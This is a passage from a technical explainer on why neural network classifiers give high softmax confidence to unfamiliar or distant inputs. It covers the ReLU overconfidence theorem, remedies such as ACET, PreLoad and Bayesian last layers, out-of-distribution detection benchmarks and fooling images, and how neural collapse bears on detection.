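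Hekler and colleagues did not measure collapse or isolate the cause of the underconfidence. Architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation could all contribute. The results also depended on the task. When the team retrained several of the networks on four medical image datasets, the convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were consistently better calibrated than the transformers.

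Language models do not fully collapse, and they are also fairly well calibrated after pretraining, according to research that Mattei and Loureiro summarise. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning can damage that calibration, and so can reasoning step by step before answering. Poor calibration can therefore arise from stages of training and use that have no established connection with neural collapse.

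## Why can confidence rise far from all training data?

Confidence can rise far from all training data because a ReLU network eventually becomes linear along any straight line leading away from the data. From then on, the gap between the largest logit and the others usually grows without limit, and the softmax turns a large gap into confidence close to 1. This comes from the architecture, so it happens with or without neural collapse.

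### The ReLU theorem

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray from the origin. A ray consists of the inputs αx, where x is a fixed input and the factor α grows from zero. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations. The proof has four steps:

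1. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, every layer is linear apart from a constant, so the logits are z(x) = Vx + a. Each pattern applies on a polytope, a convex region with flat sides. A network has finitely many units, so there are finitely many polytopes.
2. A ray that leaves a convex region can't return to it. Since there are finitely many polytopes, every ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
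3. Within that last polytope, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is row k of V. If class k has the largest product vₖ · x, its lead over each other class j is α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + aₖ − aⱼ, which grows in proportion to α.
4. The confidence is 1/(1 + Σⱼ exp(−leadⱼ)), with the sum over the other classes. Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to 1.

The argument fails if two classes tie for the largest product. When all the rows of V differ, ties occur only for a set of inputs with zero volume, which is why the theorem says "almost every" ray. Hein and colleagues therefore assume that no two rows of V are identical in any polytope. They think a normally trained network would hardly ever violate this condition.

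A small network can violate this condition and still be overconfident. In the earlier problem with one example per class, weight decay favoured the feature ReLU(x) − 1, which equals −1 for every negative x. Both rows of V are zero there, so confidence stays at 0.99995, its value at the class B training example, however far left x moves, rather than tending to 1.

### The one-input network at x = 100

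For the network with h(x) = |x| − 1 and logits 5h and −5h, the logit gap is 10(|x| − 1). At x = 100, which is 98 units from the nearest training example, the gap is 990. The confidence is about 10⁻⁴³⁰ below 1, a difference that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero.

Temperature scaling only delays this. With temperature T, class A reaches confidence c at

|x| = 1 + (T/10) ln(c/(1 − c))

Confidence reaches 0.99 at |x| = 1.46 when the temperature T is 1, and at |x| of about 47 when T is 100. Lowering the confidence at x = 100 to 0.6 requires a temperature of about 2,440. At that temperature, confidence is only 0.501 at the training examples but still almost exactly 1 at x = 100,000.

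*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows the same problem in a two-class example with a temperature chosen in the usual way. Refusing to answer when confidence is low does not help either, because these distant inputs receive some of the highest confidences.

### What collapse might change

The theorem makes no assumption about the training data, the loss or the number of epochs. It applies to networks with random weights as well as to collapsed ones, so neural collapse is not the cause of high confidence far from the training data.

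Collapse might affect how quickly confidence rises, although this is an inference from the formulas and not an experimental result. In a collapsed head, the difference between any two weight vectors has length ‖w‖√(2K/(K − 1)). If ‖w‖ doubles while the features stay the same, every logit gap caused by the features also doubles. In the one-input network, doubling the head's weights moves the point where confidence reaches 0.99 from |x| = 1.46 to 1.23. Weight growth during the terminal phase could therefore make the network overconfident closer to the data.

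This distance depends on both the degree of collapse and how the features change in the outer polytopes, where there may be no training examples. Label smoothing strengthens collapse but shortens the weight and feature vectors, so confidence could rise more slowly with distance in a more collapsed network.

### Networks whose confidence falls with distance

Radial basis function networks behave in the opposite way. They score each class by how close the input is to stored training examples xᵢ:

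zₖ(x) = Σᵢ aₖᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Far from every stored example, all the exponentials are close to zero. The logits are then almost equal, and confidence is close to 1/K.

Hein and colleagues calculate a distance at which this is guaranteed. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example, and let a be the largest value of Σᵢ|aₖᵢ − aⱼᵢ| for any pair of classes k and j. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

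r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(a/ln(1 + Kε))

For example, suppose class A has training examples at −2 and 2, class B has one at 0, and γ = 1. Each example has a weight of 10 for its own class and 0 for the other. The confidence is above 0.9999 at all three examples. Since a = 30, the formula gives r ≥ 2.71 for ε = 0.01, so confidence is at most 0.51 wherever |x| is above 4.71. At x = 100 it is almost exactly 0.5, while the ReLU network's confidence in class A is almost 1.

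### Images have limited pixel values

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. The theorem concerns the limit as an input's distance from the origin tends to infinity, but a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1 can be at most √3072, or about 55, from the origin.

Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform random noise by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. A typical noise image of CIFAR-10 size is 32 from the origin, so multiplying it by 8.1 moves it to about 259, almost five times as far as the farthest valid image.

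They also clipped the scaled noise back to valid pixel values. The networks had confidence above 95% on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images, depending on the dataset. So the networks can be overconfident on meaningless images within the valid range, but this result doesn't test the theorem, because clipping moves the images off the ray. With a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the pixel values reach the maximum, and the rest are scattered darker values.

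Other kinds of input, such as time, have no natural upper limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to the case where only some inputs grow. If a brain scan stays fixed while the time of the prediction increases, the scan's contribution to the first layer is constant. The network then acts as a ReLU network whose only input is time, so the theorem applies. The paper also reports that predictions can reach their limiting behaviour within a few years of the observed time points.

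### Training against confident noise

Hein and colleagues proposed two training methods to reduce overconfidence within the valid pixel range. Both fill half of each training batch with noise and penalise the network for confident predictions on it. The noise is made from random pixels or from training images with shuffled pixels, then blurred and adjusted to restore the contrast.

The first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds the log of the network's confidence on each noise image to the loss. This term is lowest when all K classes have probability 1/K. The second, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), changes each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3 to find the version with the highest confidence, then lowers the confidence on that version. The table shows average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

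| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| LSUN classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Both methods worked on ordinary noise, but only ACET remained reliable when the researchers altered the noise to raise confidence. Its AUROC on this altered noise was 99.9%, compared with 3.5% for ordinary training. Test error barely changed, at 8.9% for ordinary training and 8.4% for ACET. The benefits extended to house numbers but not to CIFAR-100 or classroom images, so training against noise does not ensure low confidence on other unfamiliar images.

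Ordinary training did not always produce high confidence on noise. A network trained this way on MNIST averaged only 0.463 confidence on unaltered noise, although the search could still raise it to almost 1.

ACET does not remove the problem far from the data, because the network is still a ReLU network. For CIFAR-10, it raised the median factor by which inputs had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3. For CIFAR-100, the factor was 9.9 with or without ACET. For the MNIST network trained with ACET, it was 3 × 10¹⁵, which is too large to matter in practice.

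ACET also gives no guarantee close to unfamiliar images. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retrained an ACET network on CIFAR-10, using unrelated photographs in place of noise. The network distinguished SVHN images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. After the researchers altered the SVHN images by at most 0.01 per pixel to raise the network's confidence, the AUROC fell to 4.6%.

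### An extra class for distant inputs

One way to prevent high confidence far from the data is to add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary extra class has a linear logit like the others, so another class can still overtake it far away. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, solve this by squaring the features. Their method, PreLoad, gives the extra class the logit

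z_extra = u₁h₁² + … + u_d h_d² + b

where h₁ to h_d are the features and the weights u₁ to u_d are all positive. If the features grow without limit, the squared terms eventually exceed every ordinary logit. Rashid and colleagues prove that the confidence in an original class can then never tend to 1 along a ray. For ReLU networks whose features keep growing, they also prove that the extra class wins along almost every ray.

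For example, suppose we add the extra logit h² − 10 to the one-input network. At the training examples, h is 1 or −1, so the extra logit is −9, compared with 5 for the correct class, and has almost no effect. At x = 100, the extra logit is 9,791 and the logit for A is 495. The extra class overtakes A at |x| = 7.5. Closer to the data, the network can still be overconfident. At x = 5, its confidence in A is about 0.999999. The guarantee therefore has to be combined with suitable training that brings the changeover close to the data.

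A limit below 1 can still be very high. The feature ReLU(x) − 1 stays at −1 for all negative x, so the extra logit stays at −9 and the confidence in B stays at 0.99995. This satisfies the first guarantee but provides no useful warning.

Rashid and colleagues tested networks on noise multiplied by 10,000 and on noise shifted by 10,000 in a random direction. They set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images. Ordinary networks accepted at least 99.4% of the distant inputs on each of five datasets, while PreLoad accepted none.

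An ordinary extra class gave less consistent results. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, it accepted an average of 20% of the scaled noise and 40% of the shifted noise. The reported error bars match what would happen if one run in the first test and two in the second accepted every input, while the other runs accepted none. This fits the theorem, since either the extra class or an original one can have the highest score far from the training data.

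Both extra-class methods also trained on 300,000 images unrelated to the familiar classes. On six more realistic sets of unfamiliar images and noise, the ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 51.1% of inputs on average, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary extra class and 6.0% for PreLoad. PreLoad's squared features therefore made little difference on inputs closer to the training data, and the improvement over the ordinary network there probably came from the extra training images.

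### Other guarantees

Several other methods combine a ReLU classifier with a model of how familiar an input is. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, fit one mixture of Gaussian distributions to familiar images and another to unfamiliar images. Each predicted class probability moves towards 1/K as the input becomes more likely to come from the unfamiliar mixture. If all the Gaussians in that mixture are wider than those for familiar images, inputs far from the training data are always much more likely under the unfamiliar mixture. Their theorem gives a distance beyond which no class probability exceeds (1 + ε)/K.

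Meinke and colleagues obtain a similar limit with a second network that estimates the probability q that an input is familiar. If pₖ is the classifier's probability for class k, the combined prediction is

q pₖ + (1 − q)/K

The second network's output layer has only negative weights, and it receives ReLU outputs, which cannot be negative. If those outputs grow as the input moves along a ray, the logit for "familiar" falls without limit. Then q, the probability that the input is familiar, tends to zero, and the predicted probability of each of the K classes tends to 1/K. The researchers found the required growth in every case they checked. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network.

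A Bayesian approach treats the weights as uncertain. Kristiadi and colleagues place a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights in a two-class ReLU network. In their approximation, the confidence depends on

mean logit / √(1 + π × variance/8)

Along a ray, the mean of the logit gap grows linearly and its variance grows quadratically, so the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation levels off and confidence stays below 1. Confidence can still be high. In the one-input network, if the weight for the logit gap has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, confidence tends to about 0.9999999 far from the data.

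*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) addresses this overconfidence by adding the effect of infinitely many ReLU features. The variance then grows with the cube of the distance, so the ratio falls to zero and confidence falls to 1/K. The method works on an already trained Bayesian network and leaves its average logits unchanged.

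In *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*, Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022) replace the linear function on each polytope with a Gaussian centred on nearby training examples. They also add a small constant so that class probabilities far from the data return to the class frequencies in the training set. They tested the method mainly on low-dimensional simulations, so its performance on large images is uncertain.

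### GELU and layer normalisation

Many current transformers use the smooth activation GELU instead of ReLU, so the theorem does not cover them directly. A single GELU unit levels off in one direction and grows almost linearly in the other. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small GELU networks to fit x² between −3 and 3. In 14 of 15 networks, the output grew without limit as x moved away from this range in either direction, because some units grew as x decreased and others as x increased. These networks predicted numbers rather than classes, but in a classifier, logits that grew at different rates would again push confidence towards 1.

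Layer normalisation, also common in transformers, can stop this growth. It rescales each input's hidden values to a standard spread, so later layers receive bounded values. Rashid and colleagues note that this keeps the logits bounded and prevents confidence from tending to 1. Batch normalisation does not have this effect, because at test time it uses fixed averages from training rather than adjusting to a distant input.

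*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that if an infinitely wide network trained with squared error has at least one layer normalisation, its output, averaged over random starting weights, stays within a fixed limit however far the input is from the training data. In the paper's experiments on one-dimensional data, the outputs of ordinary networks continued in a straight line beyond the training data, while those of networks with layer normalisation levelled off.

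The proof depends on how training selects the weights. Ziomek and colleagues also show that, even with layer normalisation, no single limit on output size holds for all weights that fit the training data equally well, though each network may have its own limit.

Confidence can be high even when the logits are bounded. In the earlier ten-class example, a logit gap of 11.1 gave a confidence of 0.9999, and a distant input could produce the same gap without exceeding the bound.

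Some networks become less confident as inputs become less familiar. Rocha and colleagues describe experiments by Kang and colleagues in which the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs moved towards a constant, close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. This happened across eight datasets, with convolutional networks and transformers. Normalisation may contribute to this. The softmax alone cannot explain it, because it keeps probabilities between 0 and 1 but still allows confidence to approach 1.

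## Do real unfamiliar inputs receive high confidence?

Many unfamiliar inputs receive high confidence, but usually lower confidence than familiar inputs. Softmax confidence therefore works fairly well for detecting unfamiliar images on standard tests, although it still misses many. Researchers can also deliberately search for and find images that mean nothing to people but that networks label with near certainty.

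### Better than guessing

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) notes that published AUROC scores for using softmax confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs range from 75% to 99% across datasets and architectures. One might expect about 50%, the score for random guessing, because training on familiar classes doesn't directly lower a network's confidence on anything else. Methods designed to measure uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 percentage points.

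More recent tests give similar results. *Emergent Linear Separability of Unseen Data Points in High-dimensional Last-Layer Feature Space* (Cha and Lee, 2025) tests softmax confidence on "near" unfamiliar images, which resemble the training data, and "far" ones, such as textures. The table shows the AUROC and the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images.

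| Familiar data and network | Near: AUROC | Near: accepted | Far: AUROC | Far: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DenseNet-201 | 77% | 66% | 86% | 52% |
| ImageNet, wide ResNet-50 | 76% | 75% | 86% | 54% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 72% | 79% | 84% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88% | 48% | 91% | 32% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80% | 55% | 78% | 59% |

A detector with an AUROC of 86% can still miss half of the unfamiliar images. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when a network is confident about everything. For example, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues tested had an average confidence of 0.80 on house numbers and 0.95 on familiar images, and a detector can use that difference.

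### The low-confidence zone

Pearce and colleagues give two reasons why unfamiliar inputs usually receive lower confidence than familiar ones. The first is that the arrangement of the head's weight vectors leaves a large region of feature space where confidence is lower than on most training examples. With two classes and opposite weight vectors, this region is a slab that extends to both sides of the decision boundary. With more classes, it follows the boundaries between them.

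The formula for a collapsed network can be extended to show how confidence varies across feature space. Measure a feature vector from the centre g. Let r be its length divided by the length of a class mean, and let c be its cosine with the nearest weight vector. Suppose that its cosines with the other weight vectors are all equal. The weight vectors of a simplex arrangement sum to zero, so the K cosines do too, and each of the others is −c/(K − 1). The logit gap is then rcsK/(K − 1), which gives

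confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−rcsK/(K − 1)))

For K = 10 and s = 10, a feature vector of normal length with c = 0.3 has a largest logit of 3 and nine logits of −1/3. The gap between them is 3.33, which gives a confidence of about 0.76. Doubling the length doubles the gap and raises the confidence to about 0.99.

| Length r | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
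| 1 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99999 |

Pearce and colleagues use a simpler formula that keeps the other cosines at −1/(K − 1). For r = 1 and c = 0.3, it gives 0.87 instead of 0.76, but no feature vector can have those cosines because they do not sum to zero.

A training example at its class mean has a confidence of 0.9999, so a detector can still rank an unfamiliar image with a confidence of 0.99 as more unusual. The detector fails when rc is 1 or more, because the unfamiliar image then receives at least as much confidence as the training examples.

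Most directions in feature space lead to low confidence. A ResNet18 has 512 features, but a ten-class simplex head responds to only nine independent directions. A feature vector of typical length in a random direction usually has a cosine of about 0.07 with its nearest weight vector and a confidence just under 0.2. Real images do not produce random feature vectors, so this calculation does not show how often unfamiliar images receive low confidence.

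### Changing the arrangement of the head

Pearce and colleagues tested the role of the head by fixing its weights and training the rest of the network. They trained a small convolutional network on three classes of MNIST digits for two epochs and used Fashion MNIST as the unfamiliar data. Each result is an average over three runs.

| Head | Accuracy | Cross-entropy loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
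| Trainable | 99.5% | 0.011 | 98.6% |
| Fixed simplex arrangement | 99.6% | 0.014 | 98.9% |
| Fixed, "sandwich" | 99.5% | 0.360 | 71.6% |
| Fixed, "stack" | 99.3% | 0.276 | 69.5% |
| Fixed, "lopsided" | 99.2% | 0.079 | 73.6% |

Accuracy was almost the same for all five heads, but detection was much worse with the three poor arrangements. The sandwich arrangement shows how weight vectors can be placed in a way that misleads a detector. Two of its weight vectors are opposite, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the third is at (0, 1). A feature vector at (1, 0) points along a weight vector and has a confidence of 0.665. A feature vector at (0.9, −0.44) has almost the same length and is about 26 degrees away from that weight vector, which is still the nearest, but its confidence is higher, at 0.700. This is because the third class's logit is low enough at that point to raise the probability of the class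 at (1, 0).

In a simplex arrangement, turning a feature vector away from the nearest weight vector without changing its length lowers confidence. Pearce and colleagues prove this for two and three classes and give an approximate argument for large numbers of classes.

The experiment is good evidence that the head's arrangement matters, but the poor arrangements also restricted confidence on familiar digits. A loss of 0.360 corresponds to a probability of about 0.70 for the correct digit, which leaves little room for unfamiliar images to score lower. The networks trained for only two epochs, so they probably had not collapsed fully. The result therefore supports one part of the collapsed geometry, the even spread of the weight vectors, but does not test the shrinking of classes to points.

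Trained networks usually have a head close to the good arrangement. In networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Pearce and colleagues found small biases and weight vectors of similar length, with cosines between them close to −1/(K − 1). The match was looser with many classes because related classes, such as dog breeds, had weight vectors pointing in similar directions.

### How networks filter unfamiliar inputs

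A good head does not help if unfamiliar images have the same features as familiar ones. Pearce and colleagues' second reason is that a deep network acts as a filter. Training rewards features that distinguish the classes and lets the network discard the rest. An unfamiliar image rarely contains the distinguishing features in their usual combination, so its feature vector tends to be short (a small r in the formula), to point between classes (a small c), or both.

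They illustrate this with six digits and four clothing images, shown to a network trained on three classes of digits. The digits' feature vectors had lengths of 8.1 to 10.0, and their largest cosines were 0.64 to 0.67. The clothing images' feature vectors had lengths of 1.3 to 3.9, and their largest cosines were 0.23 to 0.58. Confidence was 1.0 on every digit and between 0.56 and 0.99 on the clothing images.

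The filter was less reliable when the network was trained on clothing and tested on digits. A network trained on three clothing classes gave two of four digits a confidence of at least 0.998. When the three classes included ankle boots, the network consistently labelled digits as ankle boots with high confidence. Whether a given unfamiliar image receives high confidence can therefore depend on which classes the network was trained on.

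Depth seems to strengthen the filter. Pearce and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of convolutional layers on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, using the other dataset as the unfamiliar one. Accuracy soon levelled off as they added layers, but the AUROC continued to improve. This may explain why overconfidence looks worse in plots of two-dimensional data than on image benchmarks. A network with only two inputs has little to filter out, and the easiest way to make a point unusual is to move it far away, where the ReLU theorem applies.

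### Predictions that drift towards a constant

If unfamiliar inputs produce short feature vectors, predictions should become more alike as inputs become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, with predictions moving towards the best single answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that answer is the share of each class in the training data, so ten equally common classes would each get a probability of 0.1.

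Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested each one on a changed version of its data:

- CIFAR-10 photographs with added corruptions such as noise.
- ImageNet classes shown as sketches or in other artistic styles.
- Household objects in clip art and paintings, after training on product photographs.
- Two collections in which the classes stayed the same but the subclasses were new.
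- Skin images from patients in other countries.
- Blurred photographs of faces.
- Amazon reviews by different customers.

Unfamiliarity was measured by how easily a separate classifier could learn to distinguish the test data from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the network's predictions usually were to the constant. This held for convolutional networks and a transformer, and for three loss functions.

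Kang and colleagues found that, in the later layers, the features of unfamiliar inputs overlapped less with the directions the weights respond to, so the signal shrank from layer to layer. The biases do not depend on the input, so they increasingly determined the output. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced nearly the same constant prediction that outputs drift toward on unfamiliar inputs. The features of these inputs shrank similarly in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither, so the drift does not require normalisation.

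Two exceptions show that the drift depends on how the input is changed. Digits altered to fool an MNIST classifier had longer feature vectors than ordinary digits, and the classifier's predictions moved away from the constant. In a network that estimated age from photographs of faces, blur moved the predictions towards the constant, but scattered bright and dark pixels moved them away. The network predicted higher ages as this noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it may have treated the uneven texture as wrinkles.

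The averages also hide individual mistakes. With K equally common classes, the measured distance between a prediction p and the constant is

distance = log K − entropy(p)

For ten classes, this measure is 2.30 for a completely certain prediction and zero for a uniform one. An average of 1.15 could mean that every prediction was moderately uncertain, or that half were certain and half were uniform.

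The choice of test data also limits the evidence. Nearly all the changed inputs still belonged to one of the network's classes, so these experiments barely test how networks respond to images that belong to none. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection probably made the drift look stronger.

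### Overlap and extrapolation

Softmax confidence can fail on an unfamiliar image in two main ways. One is extrapolation, where the image's features lie beyond the training features, in a region where confidence is even higher. The other is overlap, where the image's features coincide with those of training examples.

Pearce and colleagues estimated the contributions of extrapolation and overlap. They trained a ResNet18 on each of five datasets in turn, used the other four as unfamiliar data, and compared two detectors on each network. One used the entropy of the softmax output, which is low when the network is confident. The other fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the training features and flagged images whose features were improbable under it. This second detector can flag images whose features lie beyond those of the training data, but not images whose features coincide with them. They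 therefore attributed its advantage over entropy to extrapolation, and its shortfall from 100% to overlap.

| Familiar data | AUROC of entropy | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion MNIST | 88.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

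Overlap was a larger problem than extrapolation on average, but the reverse was true on the two simplest datasets. The estimate for extrapolation also includes ambiguous familiar images, because the softmax rightly gives them low confidence, which makes them look unfamiliar.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes. Networks were often unsure how to label them, and confidence-based scores distinguished these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 models, such scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones.

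Li, Lu and colleagues argue that minor fixes cannot solve this, because a classifier learns only what distinguishes its own classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, because the network had never been trained to tell them apart. A detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

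Pretraining on more varied data can reduce the overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet on five other datasets, including satellite images, pets and flowers. Entropy detected unfamiliar inputs with an average AUROC of 99.5%, and the feature-based detector reached almost 100%. But these datasets look very different from one another, so an easier test may explain part of the improvement.

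### Can a flat boundary separate unfamiliar features?

The estimate of overlap may be too high, because it counts every failure of the Gaussian mixture as overlap. Two groups of features can be distinct even if a model fitted only to the familiar group doesn't separate them. Cha and Lee tested this by fitting a linear classifier to features from both groups. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it distinguished familiar images from SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 99.96% to 99.98%. In Pearce and colleagues' tests, the Gaussian mixture scored 88.2% and 84.7% on the same pairs of datasets. The networks were not identical, but the difference suggests that much of the apparent overlap arose because the Gaussian mixture missed information in the features.

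Collapse helps explain how an image can be easy to separate from familiar images and still receive high confidence. Suppose a vector v is perpendicular to every weight vector. Adding v to the class mean for trucks leaves the confidence at 0.9999, but a flat boundary perpendicular to v can separate the new feature vector from all the class means. With ten classes, the collapsed training features all lie in a nine-dimensional subspace. The feature space of a ResNet18 has 503 more dimensions in which an unfamiliar image can differ without affecting its confidence.

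Separation can also look more impressive than it is when there are many features. In 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 513 points, however they are labeled. Separation is therefore informative only when there are many more images than features, and it is better measured on images that the classifier did not see during fitting. Cha and Lee do not say whether they used separate images for their score. In their experiments with small networks on two-dimensional data, the separation became clearer as they increased the number of features from 16 to 256.

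Li, Lu and colleagues used held-out images and a harder task. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish the features of ImageNet images from those of ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other classes. The classifiers still made errors, even though they were trained on examples of both groups. With the largest model, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, the AUROC was more than 5 points short of 100%. Li, Lu and colleagues call this error irreducible for any method that uses the features. That claim is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

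Even when a good boundary exists, a detector must find it without knowing what the unfamiliar images will be. Li, Lu and colleagues chose the feature directions that worked best for detecting one unfamiliar dataset, which improved a distance-based detector by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at finding textures and wildlife photographs.

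Cha and Lee's own detector has the same limit. It measures how easily a flat boundary separates each new image from 300 training examples of its predicted class, without using any other unfamiliar images. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, its AUROC on far images was 92.3%, a modest gain over the 90.7% for softmax confidence and well below the near-perfect score of the boundary fitted to both groups.

### Unrecognisable images with confident labels

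The unfamiliar images in these benchmarks are ordinary pictures that nobody chose for receiving high confidence. Searching for images that do receive it gives very different results. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly altered images and kept those that received the highest confidence for each class. Within 200 generations, it produced images that an MNIST network labelled as digits with a median confidence of 99.99%, although people could not recognise them as digits.

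High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet. For AlexNet, an early convolutional network, images made of regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88% across the 1,000 classes. Images that looked like static reached a median of only 22%, though 45 classes had examples above 99%. Many of the patterned images contained a detail typical of their class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". This fits the idea of a filter, since a network that responds to distinguishing features may not need the rest of the object.

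In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment on AlexNet and two newer networks. They also tried a simpler search that starts from a black image, changes one colour value of a random pixel at a time, and keeps the change if confidence in the chosen class rises. The table gives the median confidence across the ImageNet classes and the approximate number of images tested per class.

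| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, 2,000 images | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Patterns, 50,000 images | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Static, 8,000 images | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Static, 50,000 images | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Single pixels, 50,000 images | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The low score for static in 2014 therefore resulted mostly from stopping the search early. The transformer, ViT-B/16, was the easiest to fool with static or single pixels, so newer architectures are not necessarily safer. The single-pixel search changed less than 4% of the image on average, and the resulting images were mostly black.

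Teaching a network to recognise these images helped only in some cases. Gupta and colleagues retrained each network with the images as an extra class, then repeated the searches. For ResNet-50, confidence on static fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. But the single-pixel search, now with up to 150,000 images per class, still reached 99.7% confidence for ResNet-50 and 99.99% for the transformer.

These results are compatible with a good average AUROC, because a search can find images that a random sample would miss. Pearce and colleagues sampled more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 × 9 pixels and showed them to a network trained on digits of that size. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy but had digit-like features. There are about 2.4 × 10²⁴ (2⁸¹) possible patterns. If one in a billion were meaningless but confidently labelled, the sample would probably have contained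 none of them, but a search could find any of about 2.4 × 10¹⁵.

High confidence on noise is not always rare. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had high average confidence even on noise that nobody had optimised to produce it.

A network can also be highly confident about a meaningless image whose features look abnormal. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) searched for changes that made images hard to recognise while keeping the network's confidence near 1. Softmax scores flagged none of the resulting images, while a score based on feature distance flagged them all. That score no longer flagged them all once the search took it into account.

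## Does stronger collapse help or hinder detection?

Stronger collapse often helps detection up to a point, then can hinder it. When the features of each class cluster tightly, an unfamiliar input is easier to notice if its features lie outside the clusters. But the training that tightens the clusters can also move the features of unfamiliar inputs towards the class means, where a detector that uses only those features can't distinguish them from familiar inputs.

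### Spread and displacement

A detector that reads a single coordinate of feature space shows both effects. Suppose that familiar test inputs are normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation σ, and unfamiliar ones around δ with the same standard deviation. If the detector treats larger values as more unusual, then

AUROC = Φ(δ/(σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. The result depends only on the ratio of the displacement δ to the spread σ.

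| Change during training | σ | δ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| Only the spread shrinks | 0.25 | 1 | 99.8% |
| Both shrink equally | 0.25 | 0.25 | 76% |
| The displacement shrinks more | 0.25 | 0.1 | 61% |

Measures of collapse capture the spread of training features but not δ. They also don't measure σ directly, because σ is the spread of features from familiar test inputs, which Hui and colleagues found to collapse much less than training features. Two networks with the same collapse measurements can therefore differ greatly in how well they detect unfamiliar inputs.

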